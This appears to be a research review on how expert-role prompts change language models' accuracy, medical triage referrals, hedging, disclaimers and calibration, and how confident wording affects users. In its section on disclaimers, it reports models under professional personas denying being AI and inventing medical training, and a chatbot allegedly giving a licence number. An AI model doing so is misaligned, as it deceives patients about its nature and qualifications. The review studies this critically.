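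Users can't tell from these results whether a role will help. An engineer role helped Gemini 2.0 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tailored roles helped Llama-3.1-70B but often hurt Gemma. A patient who types "You are a doctor" has no way to check whether the role helps, but a developer with a set of marked questions can test a role for a particular task. Abdullahi and colleagues found one that raised accuracy in medical triage.

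### A model from 2026

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) seems to be the only published test of this kind on a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kassis is affiliated with K-Dense, a company that publishes 503 profiles of scientific professions as prompts for AI systems. A typical profile describes a profession's methods, tools and common mistakes in about 2,500 words. Kassis compared these profiles with "You are a helpful assistant", a one-sentence role, general advice on scientific rigour and a profile from an unrelated field.

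Across nine sets of science questions, 4,488 in all, the one-sentence role changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +2.2 points, and the average change was close to zero. The full profile lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. This estimate is much more precise than the Wharton result, so any general benefit is probably small, at least for this model at the low reasoning setting Kassis used. Accuracy was about the same with mismatched profiles as with matching ones. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, it was 72.2% with both, even though the mismatched profiles included an ophthalmologist for questions about hydraulics.

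A role can easily appear to matter on SuperGPQA, because using the full profile changed about as many results as asking the plain assistant again. Compared with the plain assistant, the full profile turned 43 wrong answers into right ones and 34 right answers into wrong ones, changing 6.5% of the results. When Kassis ran the plain assistant repeatedly on a subset of the questions, 7.4% of the results differed between any two runs on average.

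A technical fault could have produced an even more misleading result. On the first attempt, provider errors caused 27.9% of the plain assistant's requests to fail, compared with 1.2% of the full profile's. If Kassis had counted these failures as wrong answers, the profile would have seemed to raise accuracy from 54.0% to 71.6%. The mismatched profile would have scored 71.9%, so the apparent gain would not have been due to expertise.

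Long roles can also reduce the number of problems a model solves. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required software tools, the model solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. It ran out of time or tokens more often with the profile, which used part of the token allowance at every step. In the first of three runs, attempts that finished within the limits succeeded about 88% of the time with or without the profile.

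### Gains in style and gains in correctness

The best case for expert roles concerns tone, format and audience. One of Hu and colleagues' examples asks for an email to a supervisor requesting feedback on a financial report. The plain version scored 7 out of 10. The version written in the role of a "professional writer" added a subject line and asked specifically about the analysis, the presentation and the conclusions, and it scored 9. This is a real improvement because a good email depends on tone, format and audience, but none of these affects the probability of a dice roll.

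Polished answers can also hide errors from whoever marks them. When Mistral-7B rated its own answers to practice questions, it rated those written in the mathematician role higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on MT-Bench, which a different model marked, the role cut Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. The two sets of questions were different, but Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were correct. They therefore switched to comparing answers side by side.

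Roles do not always help models follow instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* used a program to check whether answers obeyed explicit rules, such as a word limit, a banned word or a fixed closing phrase. With a role, the rate of full compliance fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Longer answers did not explain the drop. An email written with a role might look more professional but break a rule against commas, and a model grading overall quality could easily miss that. The experiment does not show clearly whether roles made answers more or less accurate, because the judges, which were models from different companies, disagreed.

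Roles seem to suit requests for advice better than requests for explanation. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Carefully chosen roles raised the average rating for medical questions from 4.39 to 4.46, but lowered it for explanations of concepts in all fields from 4.44 to 4.32. Across all the questions, the rating for accuracy alone was 4.05 with either no role or a simple expert role, and 4.01 with the carefully chosen roles. The carefully chosen roles also made answers more technical and less clear.

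## Emergency-physician roles in medical triage

Most effects on exam questions were small, but Abdullahi and colleagues found larger ones in medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Emergency-department roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points in one group of patients and often lowered it in another. Both results could occur because the roles made the models more likely to send people to hospital.

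### Five medical models and 1,667 patients

The researchers tested five open models built for medicine. Four were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before answering. The fifth, Google's MedGemma-27B, answers without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers compared two medical roles, emergency department physician and emergency department nurse, with a helpful assistant role and with no role. Each request described a patient and asked for one letter: A for staying home, B for routine medical care or C for emergency care.

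Of the patients, 1,466 had gone to an urban academic hospital between 2013 and 2020 with a suspected stroke or transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. Their descriptions included symptoms, vital signs and medical history. The other 201 were routine cases described by their symptoms. Abdullahi and colleagues credit these to Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, but that paper analyses 40 emergency patients. It also mentions a separate primary-care study with 201 patients, probably the source of the routine cases.

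The two groups differ in source and content as well as urgency. One consists of hospital records about a single suspected condition, and the other of symptom reports from primary care. If a role helps in one group and hurts in the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Gains in emergencies and losses in routine care

In the emergency cases, the physician and nurse roles each raised accuracy by about 20 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by about 20 points, compared with the helpful-assistant role or no role. In the routine cases, the same two roles often lowered accuracy and worsened calibration.

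The size of the loss is unclear. The abstract of Abdullahi and colleagues' paper describes gains of up to about 20% and losses "by comparable margins", but the results section puts the loss of accuracy at about 10 points. The results section also reports a 20-point drop in routine cases, but this was a drop in how often the letter the model wrote matched the letter with the highest token probability, and it occurred only in some of the smaller models. The paper shows accuracy by model only in a bar chart, so the stated 10 points is the better figure to use.

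The gain of 20 points also looks more like a best case than an average. There are seven times as many emergency patients as routine ones, so a 20-point gain in the first group and a 10-point loss in the second would raise overall accuracy by 16 points. Yet the researchers write that the opposing effects cancel out across all patients and leave "modest net improvements". Either the typical gain was much smaller, or the researchers gave the two groups equal weight, which would leave a net gain of 5 points.

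### Calibration without stated confidence

These calibration results come from the token probabilities of A, B and C. The models were not asked how sure they were, and they couldn't hedge in a one-letter answer. The study therefore can't show whether a physician role makes a model sound more certain, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues tried to measure.

A model's stated confidence in triage can be almost useless. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots had to rate their confidence in each decision. The rating was "high" in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which a chatbot rated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

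The improvement in ECE might also just reflect the improvement in accuracy, since an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more answers right at the same level of confidence. In routine care, ECE would rise if accuracy fell and confidence did not change.

### Better judgement or more referrals

A physician role might help a model recognise a stroke, or it might only make the model choose emergency care (C) more often. Either change would raise accuracy when nearly every patient needs emergency care. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, includes a baseline that puts every patient in the most urgent category. It catches every emergency and gets every low-urgency case wrong. In Abdullahi and colleagues' study, the same policy would be right for 88% of patients if all 1,466 with suspected stroke needed emergency care.

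Abdullahi and colleagues measured this tendency as risk propensity, the share of all patients whom a model sends to emergency care, whether or not they need it. Medical roles increased it by up to 21 percentage points, with the largest rise in the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT.

An invented example shows how this could produce both results. A model looks at 100 emergency patients and 100 routine patients and estimates how likely each one is to need emergency care:

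| Model's estimate of risk | Emergency patients | Routine patients |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 |
| Low | 20 | 80 |

With no role, the model sends only high-risk patients to emergency care. Assuming it chooses correctly between A and B for the rest, it is correct for 60% of emergency patients and 90% of routine ones. In the role of an emergency physician, it also sends medium-risk patients and is correct for 80% of each group. Accuracy rises by 20 points in emergencies and falls by 10 in routine care, as in the paper's results section, although the model's risk estimate for each patient stays the same. With 1,466 emergency and 201 routine patients, risk propensity would rise from 0.54 to 0.73, within the range the researchers found.

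In a clinic where only 50 of 1,000 patients were emergencies, the same role would lower overall accuracy from 88.5% to 80%, whereas in the study's mix of patients it would raise accuracy from 64% to 80%. Using the role in the clinic would result in 10 more emergencies being caught and 95 more people being sent to hospital unnecessarily.

That might still be a good trade, because accuracy counts both mistakes equally and a missed stroke is much worse than a wasted trip. Decision theory gives a rule for when to refer a patient:

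$$p > \frac{C_{\text{unnecessary}}}{C_{\text{unnecessary}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the patient needs emergency care, and the two $C$s measure how bad an unnecessary referral and a missed emergency are. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. In the clinic, 10 of the 105 medium-risk patients are emergencies, or 9.5%, so sending them to emergency care is barely worthwhile. If a missed emergency is five times as bad, the threshold is 16.7% and sending them is not worthwhile.

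### Evidence for a shifted threshold

Language models' decisions can differ from what their own risk estimates suggest. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate request, for a triage decision. They used cases from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, caught only 48% of clear emergencies. Across pairs of one emergency and one non-emergency patient, the models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, gave the emergency patient the higher risk estimate 95% to 99% of the time. This also held for GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, so an inability to recognise emergencies probably does not explain most of the missed cases.

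Yamin and colleagues told language models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Most models referred more patients when told to avoid missed emergencies and fewer when told to avoid unnecessary referrals. Assigning a model the role of emergency physician might have the same effect as telling it to avoid missed emergencies, since emergency doctors often accept false alarms to avoid missing a stroke, but Yamin and colleagues did not test roles.

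Fraser and colleagues provide an older example of the same split. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice in 15 of 37 emergency-department cases and overly cautious advice in none. In some of the unsafe cases, it correctly diagnosed a heart attack, a kidney infection or a head injury but failed to recommend urgent care. Being readier to refer patients might have fixed those answers where more medical knowledge would not have.

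A persona can change a medical decision even when the evidence stays the same. In *Consistent but Biased* (2026), several language models discussed a patient with a compressed spinal cord, and one of them chaired the discussion and made the final decision. With no persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic persona raised this to 93%, and an avoidant one lowered it to 2%. But these personas were written as rules of conduct, which are much more explicit than a job title, so a one-sentence physician role may have a weaker effect.

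A shifted threshold probably explains much of what Abdullahi and colleagues found, but it may not explain all of it. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to treat missed emergencies as five or ten times worse, the share of emergencies caught rose by about half without any increase in unnecessary referrals. A shifted threshold alone would have increased both. A physician role might likewise improve a model's decisions by bringing them closer to its own estimates. The 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT shows a hint of this, as its written letter matched its most probable letter about 4 points more often in the medical roles.

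The token probabilities could help show whether a role improves judgement or only shifts the threshold. If judgement improves, the probability of C should separate emergency patients from routine ones better than it does without the role. If only the threshold shifts, that probability should rise for both groups while the order of the patients stays about the same. It would also be useful to test a family-doctor role, because Abdullahi and colleagues tried only emergency-department roles, which they think are simply a poor fit for primary care. If a family-doctor role lowered referrals in both groups, that would suggest that job titles mainly change how readily a model refers people.

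### Bold and cautious physicians

Adding "bold" or "cautious" to the physician role was not a reliable way to control referrals. In the 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT, the cautious physician sent 72% of patients to emergency care and the bold one 69%. In MedGemma, the cautious physician sent 85% and the bold one 87%. The two smallest HuatuoGPT models also differed in which variant sent more patients. In three of the models, both variants sent more patients than the plain physician role did, by up to 4 percentage points.

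This may be because "cautious" doesn't specify which mistake to avoid. A cautious doctor might send a patient to hospital to be safe, or hesitate to order an ambulance on weak evidence. The cost ratios in Yamin and colleagues remove this ambiguity, and capable models mostly responded to them in the intended direction. But GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed its behaviour, and the Claude models changed theirs less than instructed.

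The researchers also compared two kinds of error. Over-triage means rating a low-risk patient as urgent, and under-triage means rating a high-risk patient as less urgent. They called the ratio of over-triage to under-triage errors risk sensitivity. For the largest HuatuoGPT, it was 0.01 in the plain physician role and 0.14 in the cautious one. Like accuracy, this ratio depends heavily on the mix of patients. A value of 0.14 means about seven under-triage errors for every over-triage error, but a model that made mistakes equally often in both groups would also score about 0.14, because the study had seven times as many high-risk patients as low-risk ones.

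### Reviews by models and clinicians

Abdullahi and colleagues also tested the roles on 466 open-ended medical questions designed to elicit unsafe advice. On average, three language models acting as judges ranked answers written in medical roles higher for safety, helpfulness and accuracy. Two of the judges were HuatuoGPT models that had also answered the questions. But on questions about unlicensed medical practice, the judges rated the 70-billion-parameter model as safer and more helpful with no role than as a physician.

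Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which roles had produced them. Two had more than ten years of practice and one had recently graduated. For the safety questions, they preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the judgements in which they were at least 50% confident. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43 based on only 16 answers (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

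The researchers take the clinicians' preferences as support for the model judges, but their choice of pairs weakens this conclusion. They picked 25 pairs in which all three judges had preferred the medical role and 25 in which all three had preferred the other answer. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would therefore have chosen the medical role half the time. The clinicians must often have preferred the medical role where the judges did not, unless their confident judgements came mostly from the first 25 pairs.

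The clinicians had more trouble comparing the reasoning behind triage decisions. The paper reports low confidence in 95.9% of these responses, too many for the researchers to calculate agreement. This figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table, in which clinicians preferred the medical role in 65.5% of reasoning judgements made with at least 70% confidence. That percentage requires at least 29 judgements, but only about six of the 149 responses would remain if 95.9% had low confidence. The 95.9% may instead be the share of cases (47 of 49) in which at least one clinician was unsure. On either reading, experienced doctors often struggled to say which explanation was better, and patients would probably find it harder.

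## How doctor-like answers are worded: hedges, disclaimers and technical detail

In Abdullahi and colleagues' triage test, the models answered with a single letter, but a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually gets several paragraphs. "This is a pulled muscle" and "This could be a pulled muscle" give the same diagnosis with different certainty, and numerical confidence scores don't capture that difference. An expert role might make a model hedge less, or it might make it hedge more, since doctors hedge too.

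No published study seems to have counted hedges in the same model's answers with and without an expert role. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots*, a review of earlier research, found only three studies that tested role framing, and it describes their results in terms such as agreement with guidelines, empathy and readability. *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education* (Hung, Ward and colleagues, 2026) counted hedges in 40 GPT-5 answers about preparing a tooth for a filling. The questions stressed either the patient's welfare or the student's performance, and some asked for citations. Neither change had a significant effect on hedging, but 40 answers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and none of the prompts assigned an expert role.

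The available evidence is therefore indirect. Some researchers have compared models' wording with that of real doctors, and others have tested how giving a model a role affects the technical detail in its answers or whether it discloses that it is an AI.

### Hedges in physicians' and models' answers

*The Clinical Fingerprint* (Ayadi, 2026) compared physicians' written replies to 200 patient questions from a medical consultation website with three small open models' answers to the same questions. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, are general, and the third, JSL MedMNX-7B, is a version of Mistral with extra medical training.

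In this study, hedge density is the percentage of sentences with at least one word such as "might", "likely" or "suggests". It was about 26% for the physicians and the medical model, and 37.6% for Mistral. A separate program scored how certain each text sounded, from 0 to 1. Another checked each claim in a model's answer against the physician's reply and counted direct contradictions.

| Source | Certainty of tone | Claims that contradict the physician | Subordinate clauses per main clause |
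|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.75 | – | 0.94 |
| JSL MedMNX-7B | 0.75 | 3.05% | 1.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 2.74% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 6.43% | 1.44 |

Of the three models, Llama gave the answers that most often contradicted the physicians', and they sounded nearly as certain as the physicians' own. Ayadi concludes that general models use an unjustified authoritative tone. However, the medical model's answers sounded slightly more certain than Llama's and contradicted the physicians' less than half as often. Three models are too few to establish a link between tone and error, and these results don't suggest a consistent one.

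The contradiction score may also favour models that hedge. If a physician wrote that a rash was eczema, "It is psoriasis" contradicts the reply, but "It might be psoriasis" arguably doesn't. Some of Mistral's apparent safety could therefore come from its hedges rather than from better medical advice.

Sentence length may distort the hedge density too. Suppose two writers each use one hedge per 50 words on average, scattered at random, but one writes 15-word sentences and the other writes 24-word sentences. About 26% of the first writer's sentences will contain a hedge, compared with 38% of the second's. Mistral used many more subordinate clauses than the physicians, so its sentences were probably longer. Its lower certainty score suggests that it really was more tentative, but perhaps by less than the measured gap between 26% and 37.6% implies.

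The study has other limitations. All the scoring was automatic, and Ayadi treated the physicians' replies as the truth, without a second physician's answers to show how often doctors disagree. The models were also far smaller than the ones most people use. Most importantly, no model answered the same questions both with and without a role. The closest comparison is between Mistral and its medical version, which hedged less and matched the physicians' tone. Medical training could have caused this, but a one-line role might not have the same effect.

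How much models hedge compared with people depends on the setting as well as the model, so testing more models would not settle whether models in general hedge too little. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers, and the people used about 40% more hedging words than the models. Mistral, in contrast, hedged more than the physicians it was compared with.

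Counting hedges can also miss how certain an answer sounds overall. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 chatbot answers about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the chatbot used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but built the whole answer around one interpretation. A chatbot could do the same in a medical answer by writing "this may be a migraine" and then giving five paragraphs of advice on migraines. The hedge density might be fairly high, but the reader would come away with only one diagnosis.

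### Technical depth and clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* compared one model's answers with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers without being told which prompt had produced each one. With expert roles, the average rating out of 5 hardly changed, partly because higher scores for expert depth offset lower scores for clarity.

| Prompt | Expert depth | Clarity | Safety |
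|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Simple expert role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Role chosen for the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The roles in the last row came from a set of 38 prompts that the researchers wrote to encourage professional terminology, so it's no surprise that they produced more of it. The simple role is more informative because it was a short instruction, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". That instruction still produced about two thirds of the gain in depth and half the loss of clarity, so a job title alone seems to make a model write more technically.

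The researchers noticed extra caveats in answers with specially chosen roles but did not count them, and those answers were also longer. If an answer doubles in length and has twice as many caveats, its hedge density stays the same, and it is unclear whether a reader would find it more cautious. The safety scores are also ambiguous, since they rose with the specially chosen roles but fell slightly with the simple one.

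Technical detail might make an answer sound more certain even if the number of hedges doesn't change, because a reply that names a drug, a dose and a guideline sounds researched. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* suggests a drawback. Personas made answers longer and more specific, which gave the models more opportunities to make unsupported claims about the real world. When judges compared answers on how well they avoided such claims, the version with a persona won only 22% to 36% of the time, depending on the model. The average difference in score was small, though, and for some models it was not significant. Personas also increased expert depth, and this gain remained after the researchers adjusted for answer length.

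### Disclaimers and referrals

A hedge expresses uncertainty about a particular claim, as in "this could be an infection". A disclaimer is about the speaker's qualifications ("I'm not a doctor"), and a referral tells the patient to see someone else. Doctors often hedge and refer patients, but they have no reason to say they aren't doctors. A model that imitates a doctor might therefore keep its hedges and referrals but drop its disclaimers.

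*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 without an expert role. Each model answered 227 real patient questions under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions.

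These referrals were not very selective. A doctor and a psychologist had put 77 of the questions in the lowest category of urgency, where online advice was enough to start with, but GPT-4o explicitly recommended seeing a professional in most of those cases. Patients learn little from a referral when nearly every answer includes one, although an instruction to go *now* may still help them.

Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on a single five-point scale and recorded only the highest category in each answer. An answer with both "I'm not a doctor" and "see your GP" therefore counted as a referral. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the two separately in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Of these answers, 85% recommended seeing a professional, but only 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. This gap helps explain how studies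 can disagree about whether chatbots still give warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), for example, reports that disclaimers became rarer in successive models, but it does not count advice to see a physician as a disclaimer.

The best evidence that a role can remove a disclaimer comes from *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025). Diep gave sixteen open models four professional roles and asked each model four questions about its expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" The models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of answers when they had no role or were told to be an AI assistant, but in 36.2% when they had a professional role. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models falsely described going to medical school and doing a surgical residency.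 Similarly, the "Emilie" character in the Pennsylvania petition allegedly gave a licence number.

Diep's role prompts gave more than a job title. The neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience, which is likely to encourage the model to invent a biography. Each profession also had only one wording, so the gap between adviser and surgeon may have little to do with the professions. The prompts didn't ask for medical advice, and a model that invents a residency when asked about its training might still tell a patient with a severe headache to go to hospital.

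A small change to the prompt undid much of the effect. In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon role, the models acknowledged being an AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The models could evidently acknowledge being an AI while keeping the role, but most needed a specific instruction to do so.

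The wording also depends on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians who described the same cases. Statements that the model was not qualified appeared in 14% and 6% of answers, respectively. Leaving these warnings out is reasonable if the user is a clinician, but a patient who writes like one, perhaps hoping for a more detailed answer, may not see a warning meant for patients.

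Differences between models can be larger than any of these effects. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared models from 2026 on questions about unruptured brain aneurysms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 240 words per answer and included a disclaimer in more than 93% of answers, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 98 words and almost never included one. GPT-5.4 used 1.03 hedges per 100 words when the patient feared a rupture and 1.35 when the patient feared treatment, a difference of about one hedge in every three answers. *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion.

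### Why models learned to sound sure

Chatbots may word their answers assertively partly because of how they are trained. After pretraining, developers typically show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If raters prefer "The capital is Canberra" to "I think the capital is Canberra", the model learns to leave out "I think". This does no harm when the answer is right, but raters often can't tell when an answer is wrong, so the model may learn to leave the hedge out of wrong answers too.

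Two early papers supported this account. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertively worded answers. It also reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback made a model more assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by some of the researchers behind *REL-A.I.*, found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

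Human ratings probably don't fully explain models' assertive wording. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' wording matched their own uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no instruction to express uncertainty, Tulu3-8B, a model available at several stages of training, scored 0.40 after learning to imitate example answers, 0.40 after training on preferences, and 0.38 at the end of training. The mismatch existed before preference training, possibly because the example answers were assertive. This is only weak evidence against the usual account, because it comes from one small model and the score doesn't measure assertiveness directly.

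Models from 2025 still hedged poorly by default, but some could do much better when told to hedge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on people's ratings of uncertain phrases and used it to convert a model's wording into a confidence percentage. On SimpleQA, telling the model to hedge when uncertain cut Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 54 percentage points with an ordinary prompt to 20, but GPT-5's stayed at 47.

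Tao and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer sounded more certain than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. The instruction raised this figure from 62% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 50% to 53% for GPT-5. The ECE figures leave out refusals, so a model could improve its score by declining the hardest questions without changing how it worded the rest. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 evidently had information about its own uncertainty that its answers didn't convey without the instruction.

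### Matching hedges to a model's uncertainty

More hedging isn't necessarily better. If a model writes "might" in every sentence, a patient can't tell the solid advice from the guesses. Liu and colleagues therefore measured whether a model hedges in the right places, in four steps:

1. Split an answer into separate claims.
2. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score how decisively the answer words each claim, from 0 to 1.
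3. Generate 20 more answers to the same question and calculate how far they support each claim. This is the model's own confidence in the claim.
4. Compare the two numbers for each claim.

With $\mathrm{dec}(A_n)$ for the decisiveness of claim $A_n$, $\mathrm{conf}(A_n)$ for the model's confidence in it and $N$ for the number of claims, the score for one answer is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\,\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\,\bigr|$$

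Suppose a model writes, "You have a viral infection, which will probably clear up within a week." The judge gives the diagnosis a decisiveness of 1.0 and the recovery time 0.7. Of the 20 extra answers, 12 support the diagnosis and 14 support the recovery time, so the model's confidence is 0.6 and 0.7. The gap is 0.4 for the diagnosis, which the model should have hedged as well, and 0 for the recovery time. The average gap is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

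To score a model on a whole set of questions, Liu and colleagues average these results so that each level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds completely certain would score about 0.5. With no special instruction, the 16 models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the models often sounded almost fully certain when their confidence was very low. A simple request to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2. Adding a persona to that request raised scores by only 0 to 0.05 in the five models tested.

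The prompts that give *MetaFaith* its name worked better. They describe the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity, which means that it is well aware of what it knows and doesn't know. The best version also includes examples of uncertain language. Averaged over all the question sets, it raised models' scores by up to 0.24 compared with the simple request, and accuracy stayed about the same. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts separately:

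| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Self-awareness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

Describing the model as self-aware also gives it a kind of role, so a role can encourage honest hedging as well as unearned authority. A developer could presumably combine an expert role with honest hedging by asking for a doctor who carefully separates what she knows from what she suspects, but Liu and colleagues did not test such a role.

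As with a low ECE, though, a high score doesn't mean that the hedges are useful. Suppose a model hedges every claim equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5. If its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is 0.25 and the model scores 0.75, as high as the best result in the table. So a rise from 0.57 to 0.75 could mean that a model hedges in the right places, or just that it hedges more. The correlation between wording and confidence would distinguish the two, and it was weak in most models with the simpler prompts.

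Human annotators also preferred the *MetaFaith* answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, so people don't always favour the more assertive answer. But the annotators were comparing answers for reliability and helpfulness, and someone with a sore throat doesn't read a chatbot's reply that way.

Even perfect scores would not protect users from an error a model makes consistently. If all 20 extra answers give the same wrong diagnosis, the model's confidence is 1.0, and the best-matching wording is "You definitely have a viral infection."

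### Rewriting answers to match their accuracy

A method has to compare confidence with the correct answers to deal with consistent errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this after the model has produced an answer. It estimates the confidence in the answer, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them.

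For the correction, they fit a curve to the known questions:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the original confidence and $\mu'$ the corrected one. The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the known questions. If $w = 1$ and $b = -1.35$, for example, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.70. The answer "It is a viral infection" might then become "It is probably a viral infection."

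Readers interpret the same hedge differently. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably suggest 30% confidence to one person and 70% to another. Yeh and colleagues therefore store a range of interpretations for each hedge instead of a single number. They choose a phrase by matching both the average interpretation and how much interpretations vary.

The researchers tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. Their version of ECE, applied to the wording of the answers, fell by up to 58%. A second measure, of how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right, fell by up to 66%. The method also did better than telling the models to hedge. The best results came from asking each question 20 times and using the share of answers that agreed as the starting confidence, which takes much more computation for every reply.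 Improvements on MMLU were smaller and less consistent by the surprise measure. Three language models stood in for readers in these tests, and the researchers checked them against human ratings.

This method could in principle correct the wording of an answer written in a doctor's role, however the role had changed the hedges. Fitting the curve would first require a set of medical questions with known answers, preferably answered in that role. A correction based on a model's ordinary answers might be wrong for the role if the role changes how often the model is right, as it did in the triage study.

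## Confident wording and users' acceptance of wrong answers

A well-placed hedge helps only if it changes what the reader does with the answer. Researchers test this by varying how certain the same adviser sounds. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the most careful of these tests, preregistered its hypotheses and analysis plan and had 404 people in the United States answer medical questions.

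### A hedge in front of a medical answer

Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people couldn't answer from memory or with one quick search. They could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI System A", a fictional search assistant whose text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

In the control group, every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge instead. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

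| Group | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 35.3% |

(The last two columns come from a separate, exploratory analysis, so they don't average exactly to the first. For the group with no AI, "accepted" means that people reached the same answer on their own.)

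When the AI hedged in the first person, people accepted its wrong answers 52.2% of the time, down from 67.0% without hedges. People with no AI gave the same wrong answers 35.3% of the time, so the AI did not cause all of the remaining errors. Compared with that baseline, unhedged answers added about 32 percentage points of error and hedged answers added about 17, so the hedges removed roughly half of the error the AI added. People accepted right answers about as often with the hedges as without them.

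First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" changed agreement and accuracy significantly, while general ones such as "It's not clear" did not. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. The groups did differ in how much they wanted to use the system again, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with general ones.

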